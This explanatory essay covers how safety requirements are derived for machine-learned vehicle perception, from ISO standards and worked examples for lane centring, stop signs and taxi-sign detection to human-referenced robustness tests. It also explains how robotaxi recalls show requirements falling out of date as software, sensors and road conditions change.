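# Keeping safety requirements current for learned perception systems in vehicles

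## What is a safety requirement for a perception system?

A perception system is the sensors and software a vehicle uses to identify and locate what is around it. Cars with driver assistance use one to brake for a pedestrian or hold a lane while a human drives, and cars with automated driving depend on one for everything they do. A safety requirement for such a system is a testable statement of what it must do, or never do, to keep the risk acceptable. Car makers have written safety requirements for their electronics for decades, but perception makes this harder because much of the software now consists of learned components, each of which gets its behaviour from a model trained on data. Manufacturers retrain these models and send the new versions to cars already on the road. Each version of the software and its models that reaches vehicles is a release, and a requirement written for one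 release may describe the next one badly.

### From a camera image to the brakes

A car is driving at 50 km/h on a city street at night when a pedestrian steps off the kerb some way ahead. The camera gives the software an image in the form of a grid of numbers. In the detection step, a neural network draws boxes around parts of the image and gives each box a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. Tracking links the boxes from successive images, so the pedestrian becomes one object with a position and a velocity. Prediction extends that track a few seconds into the future to estimate whether the person will keep walking into the lane. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain as the classical design. Maps and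 other sensors, including radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), also feed into it.

Any of these steps may use machine learning. Perception is the hardest to do without it, and in a common design a learned detector passes its output to conventional code. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version of this design as its test case. A trained model reports pedestrians, and a programmed controller brakes if one is too close.

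Each step often passes little more than position, velocity and distance to the next, and *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining perception with prediction, points out that errors accumulate along the way. If the detector misses our pedestrian in every other image, the track may start late and have a poor velocity estimate, and the plan is then based on both errors. But passing so little information also makes requirements easier to write, because they can refer to a box, a class and a distance.

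Newer designs may make it harder to set separate requirements for perception. In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole path from sensor data to driving as one. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to such a design to version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that many influential end-to-end systems still contain structured steps. UniAD, for example, has detection, tracking and prediction, though its designers train these to serve the final plan. A requirement about detecting pedestrians can still apply to its detection step. Such a requirement is much harder to apply to World4Drive, another system in the survey, which plans from an internal representation that its developers train without perception labels. A tester may be able to evaluate only how the car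 drives.

### Requirement, specification and operating conditions

To derive safety requirements, engineers list the hazards, which are events or states of the system that could lead to a crash, and set a safety goal for each. For the car at night, the goal could be as simple as "do not hit pedestrians". Engineers then refine each goal in stages until it becomes requirements on particular hardware and software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes this process in detail.

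The safety goal becomes more specific when it is applied to perception. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) say the requirements should list the states the system must perceive (for a pedestrian, these are pose, extent, motion, and activity) and give a detection range for each kind of scenario, with limits on uncertainty and delay. They also want a list of things that could make perception harder, such as poor light, clothing, or another object in the way.

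*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the published safety argument for an emergency braking system called SMIRK, requires the system's pedestrian recogniser to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" once the radar puts the time to collision below four seconds, which at 50 km/h is about 56 metres. Other requirements set how accurate the output must be. An example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, is that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

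To prevent braking for things that are not there, SMIRK has a companion requirement that the recogniser reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. This requirement is sensible, but its meaning changes if the developers retrain on different images, even if the wording stays the same.

The words "all valid scenarios" refer to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. For our car this might be city streets with working street lamps, up to 50 km/h, in anything short of heavy fog. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn that any description of an ODD can only be coarse. An engineer can list road layouts and kinds of weather, but the detector works on camera images, and the engineer can't list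 every combination of texture, colour and shadow that might appear in them.

Bennaceur and colleagues borrow a compact way of relating these pieces from the software researchers Zave and Jackson:

$$D, S \models R$$

$R$ is the requirement (the car does not hit pedestrians). $D$ is the set of assumptions about the world (street lamps make people visible). $S$ is what the machine must do (report the person in time, then brake). The formula means that if $D$ holds and the machine does $S$, then $R$ is met. If the street lamps fail, $D$ is false, and the car may hit someone even though every component worked as its developers specified.

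When Bennaceur and colleagues varied the conditions in a driving simulator, their braking system failed for small children, in bad weather, and for pedestrians crossing from left to right. Few engineers would have thought to list crossing direction as an assumption. The researchers took the failures in extreme fog as a sign that the assumptions were too loose, rather than as a fault in the detector.

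In this notation the specification is $S$ alone. "Specification" can also mean the full set of requirements, assumptions and operating limits that a release is meant to satisfy, and this wider sense is more useful for following a system through its updates. A specification in this sense can become incorrect because the street lamps are out, even if all its statements about the software are still correct.

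### Why nobody can fully define "pedestrian"

An engineer can specify the brake controller before any code exists. From the requirement "If perception reports a pedestrian closer than the stopping distance, apply full braking," a programmer can write the code and a tester can separately write the tests. The detector's requirement is harder to state because someone must define what counts as a pedestrian.

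Salay and Czarnecki treat a specification as a rule about a function $F$ from inputs to outputs: for every input $I$ that meets a precondition, the pair $(I, F(I))$ must meet a postcondition. The specification is complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input, and partial if it leaves the output open for some. For pedestrians, they can find only partial specifications. One is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But a person in a wheelchair with one arm out of view fails that test, and the car must avoid them too. Another is that anything eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but this rules out very little. The first rule is more useful, but it depends on "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define over a grid of pixels than "pedestrian".

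A dictionary definition doesn't settle what a perception system should count as a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot", then proposes replacing "pedestrian" with "person", which is closer to what the engineers meant. New kinds of road user also appear. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many detection datasets were put together. A detector would generally class their riders as pedestrians. Whether that is an error depends on how the rest of the car uses the classification, since a scooter rider moves much faster than someone walking.

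So developers supply examples. People label images, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Some researchers more or less treat the data as the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls training data an implicit specification, though not a mathematically precise one, and the white paper holds datasets to the same standards of correctness and completeness as any other part of a specification.

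Salay and Czarnecki disagree that a training set can serve as a specification. A specification is valuable because it covers cases that nobody has listed, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set is finite and may not be representative. Training also doesn't check the model against the examples, because it fits the model to them. They seem right, but the data still determines what the component does in cases the written requirements don't cover. A team that maintains the requirements and neglects the data is therefore maintaining only part of what determines the car's behaviour.

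The gap is mostly in the lowest-level requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) observes that engineers can state high-level requirements for a learned component completely and trace them back to hazards, but cannot complete the detailed definition. Practice seems to reflect this. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one practitioner thought it hard to have precise specifications for every function of an automated driving system, and described working with high-level metrics for things like safety and comfort.

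The missing definition limits how the system can be verified and tested. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. By that weighting, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply without a specification.

### Is ordinary software any better specified?

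*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues roughly that conventional specifications are incomplete too, and that problems blamed on machine learning come from the complexity of streets. In its worked example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked cars, and the specification has left out hidden areas where a person might be. That omission is equally dangerous whether the software is hand-written or learned. It happens because the machine operates in an open world where nobody can foresee every situation.

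I̶n̶ ̶

large part they are right, and much of the trouble with requirements in later releases comes from the street as well. What they count as specific to AI is narrower: the contents and labels of datasets, models whose inner workings engineers cannot read, and outputs that can change sharply after a slight change in the input.

Learned components also differ from hand-written code in how updates affect them. When a specification for hand-written code has a gap, the code still does something definite there, and an engineer can find the lines responsible, which stay the same until someone edits them. In a learned component, training fills the gap, and the next round of training may fill it differently. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, say that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular task) respecifies the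 system's behaviour and makes earlier validation obsolete. That may be too strong for a small update, where old results are probably still a fair guide, but someone has to show that they still apply.

### Three ISO documents and the safety case

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different kinds of hazards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera failing as a pedestrian steps into the road. ISO (2018) describes the series as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general safety standard, to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles.

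ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but its specification or performance is insufficient. Hazards caused by faults fall under ISO 26262. For example, if a camera and a detector are both working normally but miss a pedestrian in dark clothes, that is a SOTIF problem.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, and deals mainly with machine learning. Here the engineer would ask why the detector misses people in dark clothes, and might find too few images of them in the training data. Nolte and colleagues caution that the document relies on engineers having already worked out requirements for the whole vehicle, and gives no specific method for connecting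 these to the AI component.

Developers bring the results together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, reports that a United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026, and that the draft emphasises the safety case over any single performance threshold.

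A safety case depends on traceability, which means recorded links from each hazard through the requirements, data, model version and tests to the car's behaviour in service. These links let an investigator who learns of a missed pedestrian find out which requirement applied, which model was running and which test was supposed to catch the problem. If a link still points to last year's model, the safety case may look sound even though its evidence is about software that is no longer in the car.

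Suppose a manufacturer has done all of this well for one release. Over the next year, its engineers retrain the detector, and its behaviour changes in ways that no requirement covers. The company allows the cars onto unlit suburban roads, where the assumption about street lamps is false. New kinds of vehicle appear on the roads the cars already used. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) describes data, models, sensors and regulation as evolving together in this way. The requirement to identify pedestrians with four seconds to spare stays the same until someone notices that it no longer fits and rewrites it.

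## How does a vehicle-level safety goal become a limit that a learned model can be tested against?

To update an outdated requirement, engineers have to know where its numbers came from. A limit such as "recall above 0.91" only helps with safety if they can trace it to a hazard on the road, and few published examples show the whole chain. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt to show it for lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. They work at the University of York, and three of them helped write AMLAS, which they say gives only high-level guidance on such requirements.

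### From a failure rate to a lane marking

In the case study, a 1.8 m wide car travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a 3.7 m wide lane on a US highway. A learned detector finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers the car.

The vehicle-level requirement is that the car stays within a safe drivable area in all conditions in the ODD, with a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists the same figure as the International Electrotechnical Commission's upper limit for continuously operating parts at its strictest safety level. This is one failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,400 years of non-stop driving. No manufacturer can check that by driving test cars, so engineers have to break the requirement into smaller ones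 that they can test.

Perception gets two of these pieces. First, the car's estimated lateral position may be off by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row. The chance of breaking this limit must stay within $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, about half of the vehicle's allowance. Second, when the markings disappear, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds, during which the car covers 29 m. Shahbeigi and colleagues base the 0.66 m on the width of the lane, the size of the car and the curvature of the road. The figure looks plausible, since a centred car has 0.95 m to spare on each side.

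At the next level down, the lane detector has four requirements. One limits the position error of the markings it finds. Another covers false detections and uses a minimum length of 30 cm to exclude debris and scraps of worn paint, a value the authors expect to refine by testing. A third covers missed markings. The last is that the detector must not go 94 consecutive frames without a detection. This matches the 0.94 seconds of extrapolation, which implies a camera rate of 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds.

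None of this is yet in a form that a machine-learning engineer can use, so the final step sets limits on the trained model:

- accuracy (the share of all its decisions that are right) of at least 0.889
- recall (the share of real markings that it finds) above 0.910
- precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995
- an average mean squared error below 0.66 m for the markings it finds correctly

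A tester with a set of labelled images can check all four.

### A template with room for failure

The authors first tried to write the detector's requirement in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which gives engineers a few standard sentence patterns. The resulting sentence required the detector to output the positions of lane markings to the tracker when the markings are visible. A detector that outputs the wrong positions arguably meets this requirement, because it sets no limit on the error. It also makes no allowance for occasional failure and doesn't mention weather.

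They also found FRET insufficient. FRET is a NASA tool that turns structured English into logical formulas that other software can check. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes a requirement sentence with six fields: scope, condition, component, "shall", timing and response. One example is, roughly, that in roll-hold mode the autopilot shall always satisfy "autopilot engaged". This format works for a component that either does its job or has a bug. But a lane detector will be wrong in some frames however well its developers train it, and the six fields have no place for an acceptable error rate.

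The York template adds the missing fields. The last column below shows the template filled in with the lateral-error requirement and an illustrative context and confidence level.

| Field | What the engineer enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Motorway in sunshine |
| Condition | What must be true for it to take effect | Lane markings are visible |
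| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the model's output | Lateral position error |
| Relation | How the metric must compare with the limit | Shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criteria | The limit | 0.66 m |
| Input number | The number of inputs over which to judge it | More than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour |
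| Confidence | How firmly the requirement must hold | At least 90% |

The confidence field needs more work. The authors describe it both as how much of the time the condition must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement, including its failure probability. A tester would have to know which of these the 90% refers to. The authors leave the details to a later paper.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, have since added a probability field to FRET and tried the new version on more than 300 requirements. They put the field just before the timing, so that an engineer can write "if A happens, then with probability at least 0.9, B follows". If the field came at the start of the sentence, a system could pass just because A rarely happens, even if B never follows. The new field resolves much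 of York's objection. FRET's response field can already hold a metric and a limit, and its timing field can hold a duration, so York now adds mainly the confidence field and a closer link to the ODD.

Partial operational domains (PODs) provide that link. Each POD is a subset of the ODD that describes a particular situation. The engineers start with a simple one, such as a motorway in sunshine. They add another that differs in at least one attribute, such as rain, and merge the two into a tree. They continue until the PODs together cover everything in the ODD that affects the detector. For example, they include road surface quality. They may leave out ambient temperature, but they record the omission so that someone can later compare the tree with the full ODD. Each limit on the model then has a list of PODs where it must hold. In AMLAS, performance and robustness are separate requirements,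 whereas here robustness means meeting the same limit in more PODs.

The number of PODs can become unmanageable. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply the idea to a pedestrian detector whose camera has deteriorated. They list 22 things that can degrade the image, such as a scratched lens, a misaligned sensor or low light, and give each two or three possible states. They sort these into five groups and combine states only within a group, which gives 252 combinations after they remove the impossible ones. Combining across groups as well would give about 80 million. Most of those are probably not worth testing, but they include realistic cases such as a scratched lens in low light, which the 252 omit because the two conditions are in different groups. They leave for future work the question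 of which combinations matter most.

### Redoing the arithmetic

The accuracy limit comes from an assumption about how errors persist. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that misses a marking in one frame will often miss it in the next. Shahbeigi and colleagues model this by increasing the failure probability by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. They require the cumulative failure probability over 143 frames to stay below $6 \times 10^{-10}$, and conclude that the initial failure probability $P$ must be below 0.027. This means an accuracy of at least 0.973, but they then adopt a lower figure of 0.889.

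Read plainly, the growth model doesn't give 0.027. Adding up the probabilities over 143 frames gives a limit of about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$, which no detector could meet. The published figure does come out if one multiplies the probabilities together:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} \left(P \times 1.05^{i}\right) < 6 \times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P < 0.027$$

Multiplying makes more sense than adding, because the hazard requires every frame in the run to be wrong. But the factors are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1, and with $P = 0.027$ they pass 1 at the 76th frame and reach about 27 at the last one. Capping each factor at 1 raises the limit on $P$ to 0.24. The table shows how much the limit depends on the assumptions.

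| Assumption about the 143 frames | Highest error rate per frame | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frames fail independently | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5% growth, multiplied, capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5% growth, multiplied, no cap | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| One error always lasts for the whole run | $6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.9999999994 |
| 5% growth, added | $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ | Closer still to 1 |

A bigger problem is that the result hardly depends on the safety goal. Replacing $6 \times 10^{-10}$ with 1, which amounts to having no safety goal, raises the limit on $P$ only from 0.027 to 0.031. Changing the growth factor from 1.05 to 1.04 raises the limit to 0.053. So the 0.973 comes almost entirely from the length of the run and an assumed growth factor.

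The chance of a repeated error also seems much too low at the start of a run. With $P = 0.027$, a detector that has just failed has a 2.8% chance of failing again in the next frame, a hundredth of a second later, when the car has moved 31 cm. If each further frame after an error is wrong 90% of the time, the chance of the first error has to be below 0.0019. At 95%, it has to be below one in a million. Engineers could measure this persistence on recorded drives, and it would be worth doing so before debating small differences in accuracy.

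The failure budget also has a units problem. An hour contains about 2,500 runs of 1.43 seconds, so a probability of $6 \times 10^{-10}$ per run adds up to about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, some 300 times what the perception requirement allows. If $6 \times 10^{-10}$ is meant per hour, it fits within the budget, but then the paper shouldn't apply it to a single run.

The authors say they lowered the derived figure of 0.973 to 0.889 by balancing it against safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and offline validation results. This judgement may be a good one, since the tracker can smooth over many errors. But it allows about four times the derived error rate, and they don't calculate how much the safeguards contribute, so a reader can't trace 0.889 all the way back to the $10^{-8}$.

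The recall and precision limits have similar gaps. The paper derives them by combining the 0.027 with a limit of 0.798 on the share of frames without a detection, whether the detector missed a marking or there was none to find. The 0.798 is $(6 \times 10^{-10})^{1/94}$, which is correct only if the 94 frames fail independently, so it leaves out the persistence used to set the accuracy limit. Together, the two limits would still permit a recall of 0.882 and a precision of 0.866. The paper's stricter values of 0.910 and 0.995 must therefore rest on something else, perhaps a judgment about which combinations of errors are realistic.

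The three limits also don't fit together well. A model that just meets the limits of 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the accuracy limit of 0.889 has no effect. But on a road where markings are always present, that model is wrong 9.4% of the time, well over the 2.7% that the recall and precision limits were supposed to ensure.

The position limit has the wrong units, because it limits mean squared error, which is in square metres, to 0.66 m. If a tester reads the limit as 0.66 square metres, a detector that is off by 0.80 m in every frame passes, because 0.80 squared is 0.64. Yet that detector violates the 0.66 m perception requirement in every frame. Taking the square root of the mean squared error before comparing it with 0.66 m would fix this, as would setting the limit at 0.44 square metres.

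Even with these repairs, all four limits are averages over a test set, while the perception requirement is about consecutive frames. A model with an accuracy of 0.889 gets 1,110 out of 10,000 frames wrong. These errors may do no harm if they are spread out, but they would last for 11 seconds if they were consecutive. Measuring the longest run of errors on recorded video would test for the hazard more directly than any of the four limits.

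Shahbeigi and colleagues leave their full derivations to later work, which may close some of these gaps. They also say that no probability can bound a failure that happens every time a certain input appears, so developers must remove such failures during development. If validation finds any reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions are invalid and the team must go back through the safety process. The chain of requirements is useful even where the numbers are weak, because a later engineer can use it to find which assumption to check. The calculations down to 0.66 m and 0.94 seconds look sound as far as one can follow them, but the requirements below that level depend heavily on judgement.

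### A derivation that can be checked

Fewer steps make for a firmer result. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, sets a limit for an aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis and warns the crew. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The system has 12 images in which to find the sign, and confirms it if the detector succeeds in at least six. If every image has the same independent chance $p$ of a miss, the system fails when there are seven or more misses:

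$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i} < 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

The two sides are equal at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai requires 0.1 or less, which lowers the failure probability to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and leaves a factor-of-four margin. The model must therefore have a recall of at least 0.9. Unlike York's accuracy limit, this limit changes with the safety goal, and anyone can reproduce it in a spreadsheet.

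The calculation assumes that images are independent, and Pai concedes that successive video frames are not. Pai considers the assumption acceptable for setting the requirement, but not for showing that the requirement is met. To show that, testers must use realistic sequences and check the limit for whole signs as well as the limit for single images. This condition is essential because a detector that misses one sign in ten on all 12 images, and finds the others every time, has a miss rate per image of exactly 0.1 but misses whole signs at 500 times the allowed rate.

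### A single score for stop signs

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a different route for a car that has to recognise stop signs. Hawkins is also one of the authors of the York case study, and wrote this worked example for BSI, the British standards body. It starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving. An engineer divides by the number of signs the car will meet, then considers how many frames the decision software needs and how much distance the car needs to stop. Three requirements follow:

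- The component must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins names the considerations behind these numbers but gives no calculation, and no figure for the permissible misses. Whether the second requirement is strict enough depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, one false detection in a hundred frames would mean a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if the decision software waits for several detections, or checks against a map, before it brakes.

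For the trained model, Hawkins replaces all three with a single limit, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. To calculate average precision, a tester varies how confident the detector must be before it reports a sign, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, so the score also partly reflects position. The model must reach 0.90 across a range of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which make 1,728 possible combinations.

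A single score makes it easy to compare models, but it can hide a failure to meet a safety requirement. For example, a detector might find 90% of stop signs with no false alarms but never find the other 10%, however low the tester sets the confidence threshold. Its average precision would be 0.90, so it would pass the mAP limit but miss the 95% requirement. Hawkins says that developers must justify that the mAP limit satisfies all three safety requirements, which includes working out distances from the video images, but the worked example doesn't include that justification. It would probably be safer to test each of the three original requirements separately and use mAP to choose among the models that pass them.

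### Asking people what they can see

For fog, Hawkins wants to show that the model is no worse at spotting stop signs than a competent human driver. The test adds artificial haze to images until the mAP drops below 0.90, which for the chosen model happens beyond 0.5 on the haze scale. The example has no data on how well a person would do at 0.5.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) collected data on human performance for *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's either. This lets engineers set a robustness limit without fully defining "car" or "pedestrian".

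They first need a measure of how much an image has changed. Brightening a dark picture can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can hide it, so the setting on the image editor is a poor guide. Hu and colleagues instead use visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing score that is 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original. The visual change is

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

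and they set it to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture.

About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each contained a car. The researchers altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness, and had five people judge each one. For each type of alteration, they looked for the amount of visual change at which people began to do significantly worse than on the originals. This threshold was 0.48 for random colour changes, 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for blur. People could therefore recognise cars in blurred pictures that had lost nearly all their visual information by this measure.

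The first requirement is that, for all changes up to the threshold $t_c$, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the unaltered images:

$$\text{accuracy}(\Delta_v \le t_c) \ge \text{accuracy}(\text{originals})$$

The second, consistency, requires the model to give the same answer before and after an image is changed about as often as it does when the image is barely altered. It needs no labels, so a manufacturer could test it on ordinary driving footage. It also reveals different faults. One model ranked first for accuracy under noise but second to last for consistency.

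Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. They put this down to training data that did not cover the full range of changes people can tolerate. The margins were small, though. Under noise, the accuracy of the standard model ResNet50 fell from 0.9953 to 0.9908. The test also requires statistical confidence that accuracy does not drop at all, and with the spread they report for ResNet50, a model with no drop would have failed too. The result therefore reflects the size of the test batches as well as the models. The finding that existing benchmarks miss much of the range people can handle seems more solid. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) later tested 14 types of image corruption in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* and found a larger gap between people and models than earlier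 benchmarks had shown.

A car needs to locate objects as well as identify them. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the idea, used an object detector as its example. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) split detection into finding an object and then classifying it, with a separate requirement for each. A model that meets both requirements also meets the one for detection as a whole, but a model can meet the overall requirement without meeting both. The split revealed differences that average precision, the usual score, did not. Two person detectors both had an average precision of 0.39, but one satisfied the classification requirement to a degree of 0.84 and the other to 0.73.

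The human reference can't be traced to a failure rate, such as $10^{-8}$ per hour or a number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. People also fail to see pedestrians at night, so a detector that matched them there could still be unsafe. The human reference works best for deciding how much frost the detector must tolerate while still meeting the limit, with the limit itself coming from a hazard analysis like York's or Pai's.

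### What a retrained model inherits

If the manufacturer retrains the detector and changes nothing else in the car, the $10^{-8}$, the 0.66 m and the 0.94 seconds in the York chain all stay valid, because they depend on the road, the car and the way it steers. (A new camera would affect more of the chain, starting with the frame counts.) The growth factor of 1.05 may not stay valid, because it describes how one model's errors cluster in time, and a new model may make fewer errors but in longer runs. The car could then be more likely to leave the lane, even if the new model scores better than the old one on accuracy, recall and precision. The 0.889 is also partly based on validation results, so it may need to be reviewed even if the new model meets it easily.

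Hawkins's stop-sign limits are easier to reuse when the model changes. In the worked example, the developers test many candidate models against the same 0.90 limit, and they could test next year's model the same way. But they would need a new argument that 0.90 is enough, because that depends on the shape of the precision-recall curve, which is particular to each model. A retrained model may reach the same score with fewer false alarms and more missed signs. The three requirements above the 0.90 limit don't refer to the model's internals or its curve, which is another reason to test them directly.

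In the human-referenced method, retraining the model does not change the thresholds, because they come from people looking at pictures. The thresholds do depend on the kind of picture, and the one for frost was 0.84 for ordinary photographs but 0.61 for a set of tiny, low-resolution ones. The manufacturer can reuse the thresholds across releases as long as the kind of image stays the same.

The other side of the inequality does change with the model, because it is the model's own accuracy on unaltered images. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, a model meets the accuracy requirement by getting one image in three correct both before and after the images are altered. If retraining lowers a detector's accuracy in clear weather from 0.995 to 0.95, the target for frost drops with it, and the new model can pass while making ten times as many mistakes. A manufacturer could prevent this by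 fixing the target at the accuracy of the last approved release.

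## Why do written requirements fall behind the system they describe?

Retraining can undermine a limit such as York's 0.889 even if nobody edits the document that contains it. New functions, sensors, architectures, regional rules and changes on the road can do the same, and each tends to make a different part of the specification outdated. Some of the clearest examples come from recall reports that robotaxi companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These reports describe how the cars behaved, not what the companies' requirement documents contained, so any link between a recall and an outdated requirement is inferred.

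### What changes

On 20 August 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo released software that predicted the intentions of other road users in a new way. Its cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. But a car must also stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the release the software sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo car was in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus.

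The rule about priority vehicles had not changed, but it assumed that the software would find an obstruction only where there was one, and that assumption no longer held. Waymo attributes this to a change in the prediction method. That change may not have involved retraining, but retraining a predictor could have the same effect. The fix reached all 3,067 cars by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, a year later the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, and most of the reported incidents came after that date.

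New functions need new requirements. A detector's requirements cover boxes, classes and distances. Once the software also predicts where each object is going, it needs limits on how far ahead it must predict, how accurately, and how confident it may be when it is wrong. Zoox, another robotaxi company, reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* that above 40 mph its car might make "an inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour and be unable to avoid a collision. A car can make this mistake even when it locates the other vehicle perfectly.

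Prediction also adds assumptions about the world. A natural one is that vehicles travel roughly in the direction they face. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* concerns a rare exception, a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. Waymo's software may have predicted the towed vehicle's motion incorrectly.

A new sensor can change what a requirement allows without changing its wording. Engineers derived York's limit of 94 consecutive frames without a detection from a time limit of 0.94 seconds, assuming 100 frames per second. If the manufacturer fits a camera that runs at 50 frames per second and nobody edits the requirement, 94 frames last 1.88 seconds, although the correct limit is still 0.94 seconds, and the car covers 58 m in that time instead of 29 m.

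A new architecture may remove the component that a requirement applies to. York's recall limit applies to a lane detector, which an end-to-end system may not have. Timing requirements can also become outdated. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles. It treats their response delay as one of the most pressing problems and finds the existing solutions for ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. At 50 km/h, an extra second of response time uses up 14 m of the 56 m that SMIRK's four-second rule provides.

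Regional rules affect the acceptance criteria. An engineering manager interviewed for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, a study by Hina Saeeda and Soniya Abraham, recalls that at first there was only Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and that its tests have since begun to vary by country. One model may have to meet several versions of the same requirement. If an engineer corrects the version for one country, the error may remain in the others.

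Finally, the world can change while the software stays the same. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and that a spike in requests caused a backlog that added to the congestion. The company had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. The cars seem to have followed their rules, but an assumption about how many of them would need help at once proved wrong. That number depended on the size of the fleet as well as on the power supply.

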